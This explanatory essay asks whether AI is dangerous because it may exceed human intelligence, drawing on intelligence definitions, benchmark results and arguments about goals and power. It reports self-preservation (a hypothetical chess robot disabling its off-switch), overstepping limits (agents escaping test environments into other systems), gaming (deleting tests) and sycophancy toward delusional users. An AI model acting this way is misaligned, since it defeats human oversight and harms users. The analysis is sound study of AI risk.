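# Whether AI Is Dangerous Because It May Soon Be More Intelligent Than Humans

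## The claim and the background it needs

Many people think that artificial intelligence is dangerous because it may soon be more intelligent than humans. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built such a system, but they fear that companies are close to building one, that people would be unable to control it, and that humanity could lose control of its future or die out. By late 2026 AI executives, members of the US Congress and commentators on the left and the right were voicing some version of this fear.

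The best-known proponent of this claim is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In November 2026 he told Britain's Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. Hinton said that if a superintelligent AI came to see people as an obstacle, "it could easily get rid of us" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

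On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in a public statement: "Superintelligence is arriving." Wang was reacting to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found with the company's model Claude and released two days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, had certified it as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though early press reports called it unchecked. In the statement, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, Wang wrote that models have nearly solved programming and that the remaining obstacles to their far surpassing people in every field are practical: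 know-how particular to each field, and "plumbing and experimentation". In a passage quoted in Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026), Wang added that models will also be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. That would open the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps more. Wang found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over that process if nothing constrained it, but called it lazy thinking to treat that outcome as inevitable.

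Meta has a commercial interest in such a warning, because it gains when people believe its technology is immensely powerful. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. Hinton, who no longer works for Google, described an opposing interest at a conference that Egan (2026) covered in *Godfather of AI*, saying that companies that invest in AI have a motive to promise that it will not go rogue. Both points are fair, so the warning should be judged by the reasons that Hinton and Wang give.

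Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* notes that the Trump administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", but this usage is unrelated to the threshold Hinton and Wang have in mind. The claim about greater-than-human intelligence is mainly about AI with goals of its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates AI that pursues goals against human interests from accidents and misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Hinton attributes most of the risk, and all of the short-term risk, to misuse, which someone can take very seriously without believing the claim.

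### Where the idea comes from

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the risks AI poses to whole societies, traces the worry about intelligent machines to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned in 1951 that thinking machines might eventually take control. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that the difficulty was making sure the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want. A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good added that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era. That deadline passed in 2023, which is a reason to be cautious about confident dates. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* collected the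 arguments and brought them to a wide readership. For most of this history the argument was about hypothetical machines. Its proponents can now point to working systems, and how those systems are made matters for nearly everything in the dispute.

### How the systems are made

Most of the AI at issue is built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network reads passages from a huge collection of text and gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the actual next word probability *p*, its error is −log *p*: about 0.7 when *p* is one half, but 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. An algorithm then calculates how a slight change in each adjustable number would alter the error, and shifts them all a little in the direction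 that lowers it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning along the way, because they help it predict text.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In a further round of training, people or other models rate its answers, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rated answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers let the model attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer.

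No one writes down, at any stage, what the model should do in each situation. Hinton thinks this is what the public understands least. In an interview on the American programme *Firing Line*, which appears in Chinese in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he contrasted ordinary software, where a programmer spells out every step, with neural networks, where the programmer specifies only how the network learns from data. A network's makers know only part of what it has learned, so they have to test it to find out how it behaves, much as one would with an animal, and the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

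A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a browser or a code editor and give it a task. A surrounding program treats some of the model's output as commands, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues for minutes or days. A company can run thousands of agents at once, since each is another copy of the same numbers on another set of chips.

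The chips are the main expense. They provide compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which limits how large a network a company can train, on how much data, and how many agents it can run afterwards. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare models. Benchmarks have known weaknesses, since questions can leak into the training data and tidy problems with known answers are more like an exam than a job.

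Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is difficult because training reinforces whatever scores well, which is not always what anyone wanted. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests can succeed by deleting the tests. *Examining Popular Arguments* also stresses how hard it is to specify precisely what people want. Misalignment does not require malice. In the summer of 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel told CNN that the agents were "just trying to complete their goals."

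People who judge the state of AI by the products on sale are also usually a little behind, because the strongest models are often unreleased. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Testing a finished model and adding safeguards takes time, and some abilities, especially hacking, could do serious harm if misused. Wang cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months as evidence of the company's care. A company may also keep a very large model private because it costs too much to offer to millions of customers, or because it is worth more as an internal research tool. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to raise a mathematical bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

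### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the popular claim comes to something like this:

1. Within a few years AI may exceed humans in the abilities that matter.
2. Such systems would be dangerous unless people can reliably control them or the systems share human aims.
3. Today's systems are the means of building them, and the evidence of how they will behave.
4. At the present pace, safeguards and institutions will not be ready.
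5. Action is therefore urgent, and it includes putting abler minds on the problem.

A more careful argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out premise by premise, specifies the "abilities that matter". It requires AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Such a system could still be worse than people at other tasks, such as folding laundry. The review also lists conditions that the popular version leaves implicit in the word "dangerous", and the argument could fail at any of them: the systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, they are aware of being AI and of whether they are still in training, some of them have the wrong goals and seek power to achieve them, and people permanently lose out as a result.

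Because each step depends on the ones before it, doubts accumulate. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 41%. That is still far more risk than people accept from a medicine or an aircraft, so a person can doubt the premises considerably and still have reason to support action.

### Where people part ways

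Many people accept some of these premises and reject others. Mark Zuckerberg, Wang's employer, expects superintelligence and calls it one of the most important technologies in history, but finds it "surprising" that AI developers talk so much of doom. Zuckerberg wants to deliver it to everyone and worries more about a few organisations holding all the power (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, on a panel with Hinton in August, objected to "doomerism" but agreed that AI, like any powerful tool, does harm when used carelessly. According to Outlook India's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 treats loss of control as a real possibility for future systems but judges that current ones cannot evade monitoring or resist shutdown well enough to cause it. One can accept that judgement and still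 think the argument sound, because the argument relies on today's systems only as forerunners of more capable ones.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied such divisions in nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series, from April 2018 to March 2026. They had several language models break each guest's views on AI risk into conclusions and premises. On existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same speaker, and 82% of these pairs contained contradictory conclusions. They then searched the contradictory pairs for the root disagreements, those that would remain if all the others were resolved.

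| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the paired arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact (what is or was the case) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Facts make up much of the arguments but cause comparatively few of the disputes, while forecasts account for more than twice as large a share of the disputes as of the arguments. The two sides mostly want the same thing. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether new abilities will arrive gradually enough for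 safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone would get a second chance after a catastrophic failure.

The optimists also raise different objections, and answering one does not answer the others. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which challenges the premise about timing. Five argued that AI, because it is designed, lacks the drive to dominate that evolution gave humans. If they are right, a highly intelligent AI need not be dangerous even if it arrives soon. Four trusted in oversight and off-switches, and eight thought the danger lay in human misuse.

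The study is limited by its source, because guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, let alone of the public. The corpus also mixes remarks from 2018, when models could barely write a coherent sentence, with remarks from 2026. Language models did the sorting. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking the extraction, and classifying disagreements takes more judgement. Still, Koçak and colleagues point to a separate project that kept opposing experts in discussion for months and likewise traced their differences to forecasts and causal models. The discussions brought the experts little closer together, which is sobering because evidence ought to settle disagreements about forecasts, and a lot of it has emerged in 2026.

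Some of the trouble may come from speakers not defining their terms. Across all the topics in the corpus, they left about 40% of their definitions unstated, presumably because the meaning seemed obvious. "More intelligent than humans" also seems obvious, but two people could disagree about when it would be true.

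## What "more intelligent than humans" means

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was judging the same model but called such announcements premature, as CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, which makes it hard to say who was right.

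### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, and Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

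Their formal version adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so every extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The sum is infinite and nobody can compute K in general, so the measure can't be used to test real systems directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges. But it does make the idea precise. An agent scores well by getting good results in many different situations, however it gets them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry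 Kasparov in 1997, but a change in the rules of chess would have made it useless until its engineers modified it, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects that a system with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice can reach any level of skill at a known task and still be unable to do anything else. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Legg and Hutter had noticed the same difficulty when they asked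 whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult can do more.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this second definition with puzzles that are easy for people and hard to memorise. The third version, released in March 2026, places an agent in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1, with the second-best of ten first-time players as the human baseline. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1%. Every frontier model tested at launch scored below 1% overall.

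In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranked well above most people if intelligence is measured by the goals a system can reach, but below almost everyone if it is measured by how quickly the system learns something new. The model could work on open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and, by OpenAI's account, had carried out the later training of a smaller model by itself. But Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where people reliably get more than 90%.

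That gap closed within two months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for Astra in the standard set-up, where the model can carry notes from move to move. With an adapter that preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, Astra reached 99.9%. In that set-up it used 51.7% fewer actions than people did on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). AI can now learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, at least tasks of this sort.

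*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test made of one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class, so the result may not extend to other tasks. The result also depends on how efficiency is defined. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts only the number of moves, and leaves out the thinking between moves, what the model read in training, and the cost of the run, which was about $26,000 for the standard one. Chollet's original definition counts prior knowledge and experience against a system, so on a strict reading, a person who learns the games quickly may still be ahead of the model.

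### Superior in what way, and to whom

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, roughly as people think better than other animals (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*).

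*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, compares the three kinds of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Large groups do best on work that splits into parts. Bostrom thinks that each kind could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

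Today's AI plainly has the advantage of numbers, since companies can run many copies at once. It is harder to tell from the outside whether it also thinks better than people do. When a model proves something no human could, it may have found a better idea than any mathematician would, or it may have tried far more ideas than any mathematician has time for.

The meaning also depends on which humans AI is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and measures what percentage of them a system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. A much higher standard is the best expert in each field, which no human meets, since nobody is at once the best chemist, lawyer and novelist.

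An even higher standard is to be more intelligent than a whole organisation or civilisation. Chollet observes that companies, markets and science as an institution fit the usual definitions of intelligence, since they adapt and reach goals in many circumstances, and that people don't call them intelligent only because they aren't enough like us. This standard matters for the argument about danger because an AI that turned against people would face governments, companies and armies, which can do a great deal that no individual can.

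### The milestones

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived mostly because they use different standards. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg separates two stages: minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI, which covers everything human minds can do, including rare feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. To establish minimal AGI, Legg would first test a system on all the typical tasks, then have teams with full access to its workings search for months for something it could not do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

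Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for the higher stage. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* describes his "Einstein test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people would pass this test, so a system could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and still fall far short of Hassabis's.

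Forecasters have moved to milestones that depend less on the word "intelligent". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two, the superhuman AI researcher and "top-expert-dominating AI".

| Milestone | Compared with | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | A typical person | An agent can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do |
| Full AGI | The whole range of human minds | AI can do everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements |
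| Superhuman AI researcher | A team of the best human AI researchers | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | The best expert in each field | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | The best expert in each field | AI greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task |

AI need not pass these thresholds in order. The superhuman AI researcher threshold covers a single occupation and compares whole teams, so speed and numbers count as much as quality. A company could reach it with AI that still failed at things most people do every day. Bostrom's critics also argue that the last row is less clear than it looks. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three different conceptions of intelligence in his book and little discussion of which one his argument depends on.

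### Whether minds can be ranked at all

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, *Wired*'s founding editor Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions and no common scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it does poorly at other mental tasks. Calculators have long surpassed people at arithmetic, and search engines at recall, but nobody calls them superhuman. Kelly also argues that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each task less well than a mind specialised for it.

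Kelly has a point about the scale. Psychologists can place people on a single scale because their scores on different mental tests correlate. For example, people who reason well with words are usually above average at spatial puzzles too. The common element is called *g*, for general intelligence. But *g* describes how people differ from one another, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. Fit people tend to be good at running, swimming and throwing, but the human body is useless on the surface of Venus. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, which would make it an odd target for "general" AI.

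The comparison can still be meaningful without a single scale for intelligence. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* uses baseball as an example. Playing center field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and no single scale measures them all. Still, every professional center fielder is a better player than the post's author because they are far better at each skill. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same reply to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, arguing that a machine could surpass people in every dimension that matters. He adds that a machine would not have to do so to be dangerous. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive because humans allow it.

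Russell's chimpanzee example is the better argument because it focuses on the consequences of differences in intelligence rather than on the ranking. A species can lose control of its future to another species even if it is better than that species at some things.

Kelly's claim about trade-offs is weaker. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the constraints on evolved brains do not limit artificial minds. An AI running in a data centre, for example, is not limited by the size of a skull. Astra, a general-purpose model, scored close to the maximum on a test of research mathematics and a test of unfamiliar games in the same month.

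When a system is ahead of humans on most abilities and behind on a few, an overall score requires deciding how to weight them. If it scores 100% on one ability and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 55%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a family of averages, computed by raising each score to a power *p*, taking the mean, and then taking the *p*-th root. The result is the ordinary average at *p* = 1, drops to about 32% as *p* approaches 0 and to 18% at *p* = −1, and approaches the weaker score, 10%, as *p* falls further. The choice of *p* determines how far a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another, and no experiment can settle that choice. Burnell and colleagues prefer not to combine the scores. They propose a profile that shows the system's position among the human sample on each of ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition.

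### The systems of late 2026

No one has yet completed such a profile. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March that good tests were lacking for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). But the existing results are uneven enough across abilities to be informative.

AI has surpassed the best mathematicians on at least some problems. The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. Alpöge steered the early work, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI.

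Results in physics look similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

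Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. Astra scored 57.2% on it with tools such as web search, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. No single person knows enough to do well in every subject, so the exam is suited to comparing AI with the best expert in each field.

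The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests something closer to a job. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. Anthropic's announcement gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the best result reported for any model, and about 21% for Astra.

| Test | Best score when the test was new | GPT-6 Astra |
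|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | about 21% |

All the scores in the last column belong to one model. This matters because it is easy to combine the best results of several models and describe an AI that does not exist. The AGI Society gives an example. Within days of Huang's announcement, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof and Astra then formalised and checked it, so the discovery does not count as Astra's.

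Researchers use the word jaggedness for this pattern, in which one system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This is probably partly because training works best on tasks where a computer can check the answers, and a computer can't check whether a client will like an animation. Freelance projects also tend to be long and have vague instructions, and the worker has to keep many files consistent. This fits with Hassabis's view that AI still can't learn continuously from experience, remember over long stretches or reason consistently, which Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

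A system that solves nearly all of FrontierMath but fails most freelance projects is not more intelligent than the best expert in each field. It does worse than ordinary professionals more often than not, which rules out top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence. Whether it is more intelligent than a typical person is much less clear, because a typical person would fail most of these projects too. Few people can produce an architectural drawing or a computer animation that a client would pay for, let alone both. The more likely reason current models fall short of minimal AGI is that they sometimes fail at things most people manage, such as learning a job over several weeks and still knowing it the following month.

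The argument that AI is dangerous depends less on whether AI is more intelligent than humans overall than on which of its abilities are strong. Joe Carlsmith's version requires only that AI outperform humans at the tasks that bring power, which an uneven system could do while remaining a mediocre freelancer. But taking power would presumably be a long, messy project with no answer key, the kind of work at which present models are weakest. A 41% success rate on paid projects is somewhat reassuring about today's models, but the rate was 2.5% a year earlier, so it is a poor basis for confidence about next year's.

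### Whether a thousand agents are one intelligence

AI companies run their models in large teams, and it is unclear whether to judge the single agent or the team. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses the next action, whatever happens inside it. A thousand agents that share information and work towards one goal therefore count as one agent, as a company does. To be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, they would also have to outperform every existing organisation across many general fields, and no known team of agents is close to doing that.

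Making many attempts at a task helps more when software can identify the good results. Suppose that a single attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the probability that a thousand of them include at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is more than 99.99%, and a proof checker can find it. If the task is to make an animation, a person has to watch the attempts to find a good one. This may be another reason why AI is so much further ahead in mathematics than in freelance work.

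Copies of one model are not really independent, either. They have the same weights and are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas people in a company bring different knowledge and habits. *Superintelligence 5* counts such diversity among the strengths of human groups. Copies have compensating strengths, since they could share memories and would not have to be persuaded to pursue a common aim. Large human organisations devote much of their effort to sharing knowledge and getting people to work towards the same aim.

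A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using the same model in different set-ups. A columnist for ITWeb asks whether the intelligence that people praise belongs to the model alone or to the whole arrangement behind its performance, including data centres and people who correct errors. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, with its tools, because that is what people will deploy. They admit that by the same logic a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. By their standard, the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis consisted of Claude, the software that checked its steps and, for much of the process, Alpöge.

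## Why greater intelligence might be dangerous

Superior ability is not dangerous by itself. The chess program Stockfish, for example, can beat every human player but threatens nobody. The popular claim therefore needs a further argument for why greater intelligence would make AI dangerous. Its supporters often make that argument by comparing humans with gorillas.

### The gorilla comparison

Gorillas, like the chimpanzees in Stuart Russell's reply to Kevin Kelly, survive only because people allow it, even though gorillas are much stronger than people. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the risk that people will end up in the same position relative to machines. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that people could no more control a superintelligence determined to resist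 them than gorillas could control humans.

The comparison with gorillas shows that a cleverer species can decide the fate of a stronger one without hating it. People who clear forest in central Africa generally want farmland, timber or minerals, and the gorillas lose their habitat as a side effect. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who made the same point by saying that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without any malice toward the ants.

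But developers design AI systems, test them and choose which ones to keep, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Evolution also gave humans hunger, ambition and a need for land, and a machine might have none of these. One unarmed person in a forest does not rule over the gorillas there, because human dominance depends on tools, language and cooperation among huge numbers of people. These took thousands of years to build up, so the comparison gives little idea of how fast a new kind of intelligence could become dominant. It also leaves open whether AI would care about people, as some people care about gorillas.

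### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we should not rely on a very intelligent machine also being wise and kind. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Legg and Hutter's formula shows why this is plausible, because it measures how much reward an agent collects, whatever the reward is for. A machine that is superb at making paperclips (Bostrom's example) could score as well as one that is superb at curing diseases.

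Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligent minds would reach the same moral insights, and that a machine could recognise moral truths and still not act on them, as people often do.

However, the thesis is only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. How likely one is depends on how developers train it and on what follows from having any goal.

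### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

For example, suppose the robot's only goal is to play as many good games of chess as possible, and it expects to play 1,000 if it stays on. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 games. Disabling the switch would take as long as 5 games, leaving time for 995. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though it doesn't fear death and nobody gave it a wish to live. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble following this reasoning.

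The same calculation gives the robot a reason to get a second computer, since it could then play 2,000 games. If its owner wanted it to spend half its time on checkers, it would expect to play only 500 games of chess. It would resist the change because it judges it by its current goal, as *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out. Energy, money and information would also help it. Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies it to an AI that manages a company's supply chain, which could gather resources and keep its options open simply because this helps it run the supply chain efficiently.

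A penalty for touching the switch would deter the robot only if it outweighed what the robot could gain. If the robot lost 200 games for doing so, it would expect only 795 by touching the switch and would leave it alone. But if it could also take over a data centre and play 10,000 games there, the penalty would be too small to matter. Its designers could forbid tampering whatever the gain, but they would then have to define tampering and decide, for example, whether it includes persuading the owner to go on holiday.

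### How far the argument reaches

The robot is an extreme case because it pursues one goal without limit. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined whether the argument holds more generally. In a simple case, an agent can turn left, which leads to one fixed outcome, or right, which leads to a free choice among nine others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should treat each of the ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, and so expect it to turn right nine times out of ten.

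Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for them, and defines it in four ways. Under three of the definitions, he proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. He also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of positions. For some pairs, nobody can say which position an agent will choose without knowing what it wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers A, which avoids the disaster for certain, while B avoids it with probability 5/6. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes prefers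 B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

This problem mostly disappears when an agent has a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power, because it could then bring about whichever outcome it prefers. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that has a good chance of taking over than for one that is merely cleverer than most people. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the argument about what AI will do in a world with many powerful agents, where trying to gain more power is risky and requires sacrifices.

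One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict begins when the parties want different things and will not give way. The danger therefore depends largely on whether developers can give AI the goals they intend.

### Why developers may not get the goals they want

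Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think that developers can't do this with present methods. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something whose pursuit would destroy humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

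The second premise is based on how developers train AI. Training rewards behaviour, and quite different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Squirrels that hoarded nuts survived more winters, so evolution gave them an urge to hoard but no understanding of winter or reproduction. Humans came to like sweet food because it was usually nourishing, and they still liked it once they could manufacture sweets that weren't nourishing.

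They see the same thing in language models. If people reward answers they like, a model that aims to help and one that aims to please will receive similar scores in training. The two behave differently when someone is slipping into a delusion and a helpful answer would be unwelcome. Some models have kept flattering such users.

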